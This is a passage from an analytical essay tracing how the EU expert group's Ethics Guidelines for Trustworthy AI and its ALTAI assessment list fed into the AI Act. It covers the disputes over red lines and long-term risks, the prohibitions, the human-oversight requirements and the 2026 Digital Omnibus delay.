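The group thought the probability of such developments might be very low but the harm very high, and it recommended investing resources to reduce the uncertainty.

Klöver and Fanta wrote that this section had "disappeared completely", but they then quoted a footnote that remained. The final text also keeps a paragraph calling for regular assessments of high-impact concerns that can be hypothesised over a longer time horizon. The footnote lists general AI, consciousness, moral agents and superintelligence as possible examples, and adds that many members consider these unrealistic. The group cut much of the section, dropping the explanations of what could go wrong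 and replacing a call for investment with a call for periodic review.

Industry may have had little to do with the removal of the long-term risks. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, both academics, had threatened to withdraw if those concerns stayed in. They print no response from either, and Floridi's published comments to EUobserver are about his funding. If the report is accurate, two of the group's best-known ethics experts threatened to leave to get the long-term risks removed, as industry representatives allegedly did to get the red lines removed. The report also fits Smuha's remark, made about beneficence, that members' opinions often did not follow their backgrounds.

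Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment. He had helped Metzinger prepare some passages for the Guidelines, but none made it into the final version. He also quoted Metzinger's more favourable judgments, that the text's legal anchoring in European values was "excellent" and its selection of principles "at least acceptable". In Metzinger's view, the group had destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

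In the excerpts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger called the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also called them the best in the world on the subject, because he thought the United States and China had nothing comparable.

### The bans in the Recommendations

In June 2019, less than three months after the Guidelines, the same group proposed a ban on AI-enabled mass-scale scoring of individuals. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary from an organisation that three of the group's members founded, lists this ban first among the key proposals. It also lists countering commercial surveillance and defining red lines in dialogue with stakeholders. Ní Cheallacháin adds that the group pointed out the harmful effects of autonomous weapons and cyber-attack tools, and suggested "risk classes" so that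 stricter rules would apply to greater dangers.

Nearly half the group's members came from industry, but it still asked for a prohibition, which counts against the view that its composition decided everything. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed over the red lines, shared responsibility for drafting the proposals on regulation. Chivot complained that the group had doubled down on ethics.

But the ban was narrower than Metzinger and Bergmann's list. The group again left defining red lines to a later discussion, and it warned against excessive regulation. Fudzilla, a technology news site, pointed out that nobody could tell whether "mass scoring" would cover insurers, lenders or social media platforms. Pachl later described the section on regulation as "rather watered-down".

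Access Now welcomed the ban and the call for stronger limits on biometrics, but it wanted the next Commission to turn them into concrete policies and consult a more diverse set of people. Molavi (2019) also questioned the group's diversity, argued that the next step had to be law enforcement, and proposed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an alternative framework for AI. The AI Act eventually prohibited certain uses, including some forms of social scoring.

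### Criticism of what the group took for granted

In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, Veale (2020), a law lecturer at University College London, found significant deficits in the Recommendations that a few bans would not repair. He criticised how the group framed the problem and whose expertise it drew on. He also argued that it failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure behind modern information economies, and the "practices of optimisation" that run on them. A platform that constantly adjusts what millions of people see to keep them watching or buying has power over them even if each of its algorithms is accurate and fair. A list of forbidden uses or a checklist for individual systems may leave that power untouched.

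Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, closely read the Guidelines for signs of industry's influence, using the political theory of Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe. In this theory, an "empty signifier" is a word that people with conflicting aims can all support because its meaning stays open. "Sustainability", for example, can unite people who want green growth with people who want to shrink the economy. Such a word helps hold a coalition together, but one member usually gets to decide what it means in practice, a position Laclau calls hegemony.

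In the Guidelines, according to Stamboliev and Christiaens, "trustworthy" unites lawyers, ethicists and industry, who correspond to the lawful, ethical and robust components. They do not think the vagueness makes the term useless, since without it the coalition might never have formed. But they find three signs that industry holds the leading position:

- Ethics comes after innovation. The group treats more AI as inevitable and gives ethics the job of a "fire extinguisher" that limits the damage.
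- The section on trade-offs covers conflicts between ethical principles and leaves out conflicts between ethics and profit. When Amazon's recruitment software turned out to be biased against women, the clash was between fairness and cheap screening of CVs.
- The assessment list addresses managers. Questions such as whether "you" assessed "your data sets" make sense to someone who runs a company, and none to a person whose application its software rejected.

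The point about profit is the most convincing, because a developer who follows the group's procedure can weigh privacy against accuracy in great detail without recording that the safer design costs more. The other points are weaker. Klöver and Fanta note that the Guidelines call for an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before the technology is developed, so the comparison to a fire extinguisher, which is used once a fire has started, fits poorly. The checklist addresses developers because it is meant for them to use. It is also odd to treat robustness as industry's demand, since a company under pressure to launch may find safety testing as inconvenient as ethics.

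Stamboliev and Christiaens acknowledge that they offer a partial reading of one document, and that real people do not divide neatly into "ethics" and "industry". They also say that industry's leading position does not mean it consistently silenced ethical criticism.

### From changed wording to influence

None of these readings shows who changed a sentence. The public consultation and the meeting with member states came between the two versions, so any of several parties could have prompted a given edit. Microsoft's praise for "critical concerns" shows that the company liked the wording, but not whether DigitalEurope pushed for it. Comparing the drafts is more useful for correcting exaggerations, such as the report that the long-term risks had vanished, and for finding cuts that the critics did not emphasise, such as the sentence against government scoring.

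The dispute over red lines is mostly about what happened before December 2018, and the evidence for that period is the testimony of Metzinger and Pachl. The workshop papers, successive working drafts and meeting minutes could confirm or contradict their accounts. Even these records would not show the effect that Abdalla described, because a proposal that nobody in the room would have made would never have been in a draft to be deleted.

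## How the Guidelines and the assessment list fed into the AI Act

ALTAI turned the seven requirements into questions that a company could answer about its own system. Some of those questions became legal duties in the AI Act four years later.

### The assessment list

More than 350 stakeholders took part in the 2019 pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. Their feedback led to a shorter list. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, explains that the group also removed overlapping questions, cut adjectives that were open to interpretation, and separated legal obligations from recommendations, a distinction the Guidelines had often blurred.

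*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on hospital AI, counts 63 questions in the assessment list, divided into seven blocks, one for each requirement. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) found in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* that robustness has the most questions and non-discrimination the second most. Developers must say, for example, whether they can trace the data behind a decision, whether they have hired people to attack the system, and whether independent third parties could audit it. A yes or no is rarely enough, because a team has to justify choosing one safeguard over another, which takes knowledge of law and security as well as software.

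Barry O'Sullivan's team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork built an online version of the assessment list. The user picks from set answers or types in text, and the tool produces a seven-pointed "spider" diagram of scores and a list of suggested improvements. It does not show how much each question counts or what happens to the typed answers. No outsider checks the answers, and users do not receive a certificate for a high score.

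Radclyffe and colleagues welcomed ALTAI for moving the debate from principles to procedures, but they found several things missing:

- The score takes no account of risk. Software that allocates seats on a plane faces the same questions as software that flies it.
- The group recommended assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights first, but a system that failed this assessment could still score well on ALTAI.
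- Organisations mark their own homework.
- A company cannot compare its score with those of its peers, or with what people could reasonably expect of a firm its size.

The complaint about size is the least convincing, because a rejected job applicant suffers the same harm whether a start-up or a multinational made the software. The AI Act later addressed the first two complaints by sorting systems by risk and requiring some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but it only partly addressed the third.

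Radclyffe and colleagues also recommended ALTAI to industry as a way to reduce reputational risk. If a system with a high score failed, its maker could say it had done everything reasonably expected, which is the kind of defence critics had in mind when they feared ethics washing.

Published uses of ALTAI come largely from research projects. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* reports that partners in SHAPES, a European project on technology for older people, found the tool reliable and easy to use. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes a factory system that scored lower on human oversight and societal well-being than on the other requirements, but the tool recommended no improvements for either. In medicine, *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* adopts ALTAI as a "procedural anchor" for putting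 general principles into practice. These are careful users with a professional interest in the subject, so their experience reveals little about ordinary companies.

### From the Recommendations to the Commission's proposal

The group asked for risk-based regulation in its Recommendations of June 2019, with stricter rules where harm is more likely or more serious. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed its own five-level scheme that October, so the group was not the only source of the idea. Ursula von der Leyen had already promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days as Commission President.

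Within the 100 days, the Commission published a consultation document, the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence of February 2020. The paper proposed binding rules for high-risk uses only. An application would count as high-risk if both its sector and its use were risky, so a hospital's appointment software would normally not qualify, even though health care is a risky sector. The suggested duties covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with special rules for remote biometric identification.

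Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology who had also belonged to the group, complained in Tagesspiegel Background, a German news service, that the Commission had ignored its experts. The complaint is wrong about the seven requirements, because the Commission based its list of duties on the Guidelines. The Commission also reported a finding from the ALTAI pilot that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The AI Act later included articles on all three. The complaint is fairer about prohibitions, since the group had asked for a ban on mass scoring and the White Paper contained no bans. The Commission offered only a "broad European debate" on face recognition in public places.

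The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. In the explanatory memorandum, it said the requirements for high-risk systems were derived from the group's voluntary Guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted. It used this history to argue that the requirements were feasible, and said many diligent companies already met them. The proposal took its legal structure, however, from EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer assesses its product against set requirements and attaches a CE mark before selling it.

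### Parliament's general principles

The European Parliament tried to give the Guidelines a wider role. Its position of 14 June 2023 included an Article 4a with six general principles for all AI systems, taken from the seven requirements but without accountability. Operators were to make their "best efforts" to follow the principles, and the article created no new obligations for systems outside the high-risk category, although people often describe it as an attempt to make the Guidelines binding on everyone.

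Even this was dropped in the negotiations with the member states. The seven requirements ended up in the preamble, where *Recital 27*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls them "non-binding ethical principles". The group had called them "requirements". According to *Recital 7*, on the European Commission's AI Act service desk, the common rules for high-risk systems should also take the Guidelines into account. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no obligations of their own.

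### What became of the seven requirements

The binding versions are mostly in Articles 8 to 15, which apply only to high-risk systems. The table uses the amended text from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, and adds relevant provisions from elsewhere in the Act.

| Requirement | Duties for high-risk systems | What is missing or voluntary |
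|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14 | Most of "agency", the user's own informed choice |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, on the quality of data | Privacy, which the Act leaves to the GDPR |
| Transparency | Articles 12 and 13 | Article 13 covers information for the organisation using a system, not for the people it affects |
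| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, on examining data for bias; Article 16, on accessibility | Consulting affected people; diverse design teams |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None in Articles 8 to 15 | Nearly everything |
| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12, on documentation and logs; Article 17, on quality management | Compensation for harm |

Other provisions fill some of these gaps. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system, and Article 50 requires chatbot providers to make sure users are told they are talking to a machine. Compensation is a larger gap, because the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

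Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. The maker of CV-sorting software still assesses its own product, although an authority can now inspect that assessment and impose a fine.

### Societal and environmental well-being

The Commission left this requirement out of the list of duties in the White Paper, and it never became a duty for high-risk systems. Parliament's 2023 position would have required such systems to be able to log their energy consumption, but the negotiators dropped that provision.

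Article 1 of the AI Act lists environmental protection and democracy among the things the Act protects. Providers must report "serious incidents", which include serious harm to the environment. But under Article 9, they need only manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider may therefore have to report environmental damage that it had no duty under the Act to anticipate.

Some parts of the Guidelines appear elsewhere in the AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document known or estimated energy consumption. Systems intended to influence elections count as high-risk. Beyond these rules, Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which may cover the Guidelines, energy-efficient design, accessibility and inclusive development teams. According to Recital 165, companies may apply such extra requirements to any system, high-risk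 or not.

Product safety law helps to explain why well-being fared so badly. An inspector can test whether a medical device gives accurate results, but no single manufacturer can certify that AI's effect on public debate or electricity demand is acceptable, because that effect comes from thousands of systems together. Veale had criticised the Recommendations on similar grounds.

### The prohibitions and the old red lines

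Unlike the Guidelines, Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. It only partly covers the red lines that Metzinger and Bergmann had reportedly drafted.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Citizen scoring | Banned if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context |
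| Automatic identification by face recognition | Banned for police in real time in public spaces, with exceptions |
| AI systems that operate in disguise | Allowed, with a duty under Article 50 to tell people |

The exceptions for face recognition are broad. With prior authorisation from a court or independent authority, police may use it to search for missing people and certain victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. In an emergency, they can start without authorisation if they request it within 24 hours. Identifying someone later from recorded footage is allowed but classed as high-risk.

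The Commission's 2021 proposal had four prohibitions, and its ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities. Parliament and the member states extended that ban to companies. Parliament also pressed for most of the new prohibitions, including those on building face databases from scraped images and on inferring emotions at work or school. Another new prohibition forbids using profiling alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. The Guidelines had used predictive policing as an example of a trade-off to weigh case by case.

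Elected politicians therefore did much of what the expert group had failed to do. Metzinger's red lines still show that prohibitions were a practical option in 2018. The Act could not have settled the question of autonomous weapons while leaving defence to the member states.

### Human oversight from the Charter to Article 14

One requirement is easy to follow all the way through. Suppose a company buys software that sorts CVs and rejects the weakest.

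1. The Charter protects dignity and liberty. An applicant is a person with a claim to be treated as one, and not just an entry in a ranking.
2. The group drew from these rights the principle of respect for human autonomy. A recruiter, and not the software, should decide who gets an interview.
3. The Guidelines turned the principle into the requirement of human agency and oversight. The recruiter could review every rejection or monitor the results for strange patterns, and the company could decide not to use the software at all.
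4. In ALTAI, the developer answers questions about its safeguards. One of the samples that Radclyffe and colleagues give is whether the system has a "'Stop' button or procedure" for breaking off an operation safely. A developer that answers no gets a lower score and perhaps some advice. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* lists evidence that could support a yes in medicine, including screen controls for overruling the system, escalation policies and training materials.
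5. Article 14 requires the provider to design the software so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and halt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". A provider that ignores this risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Article 14 of the AI Act repeats the stop button almost word for word from the first version of the checklist, published in 2019. The White Paper had also suggested one for driverless cars. Article 14 adds a warning about "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a greater danger for the recruiter than a runaway program, since someone who agrees with 200 rankings in a row may stop reading the CVs.

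Other parts of the oversight requirement became narrower in the Act. The group wanted oversight for AI in general, but Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. It requires that the recruiter be able to disregard the software in a particular case, but doesn't cover the company's decision whether to use AI for hiring at all. The law also cannot make the recruiter pay attention. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which may help if they also get enough time.

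### How the Digital Omnibus changed the rules

Article 14 was due to apply to the CV software from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the AI Act. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, as Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

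| | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Employers take measures to ensure a sufficient level, as best they can | Employers take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level |
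| AI in machinery | Directly under the high-risk rules | Under machinery law, with matching requirements due by 2 August 2028 |

The legislators gave their reasons in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026): technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late. The standards matter because a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

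The Omnibus also added a prohibition to Article 5, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to systems made for this purpose and to those whose makers failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices.

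In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the Omnibus's changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only bought itself time. She is right that Articles 8 to 15 keep nearly all their content, and the wording of Article 14 is unchanged. But the Omnibus changes which systems have to meet them. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI in a regulated product no longer has to meet them if it serves only convenience or efficiency and its failure would endanger nobody. The Commission can also set aside individual requirements where other product laws protect people equally well.

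The delay also has a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market on the start date unless its design later changes significantly. If one copy of a product is lawfully on sale by then, the provider can keep selling identical copies. A firm that launches its CV software in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design may never have to install the stop button for its private customers. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

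### Preparation or delay

Smuha, the group's coordinator, saw the Guidelines as preparation for law, and the drafting history supports this view. The group had more influence than expert groups usually do. The Commission credited it in writing, included most of its requirements in the high-risk rules, and used the pilot to find gaps in existing law and to show that companies could cope with the requirements.

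The argument that the Guidelines delayed legislation rests on dates. The first prohibitions applied in February 2025, almost six years after the Guidelines, and the main duties for uses such as recruitment will apply more than eight and a half years after them. Companies had voluntary principles for most of that time. However, EU law is slow even without an ethics debate. Radclyffe and colleagues noted that data practices that began with the web cookie in 1994 did not come under the GDPR until 2018, and estimated that AI rules moving at the same speed would arrive in the mid-2030s. Von der Leyen also promised legislation only three months after the Guidelines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had reduced the pressure to legislate.

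The 2026 postponement gave companies more time, but it happened because standards were late and authorities were unprepared, and ethics guidelines played no visible part. There is also no public record of the Commission shelving a bill in 2019 because the group was still deliberating. Metzinger's charge is stronger for the many systems outside the high-risk category. The maker of a shopping recommender must avoid the prohibited practices and comply with other laws, such as the GDPR, but can still treat most of the seven requirements as optional.
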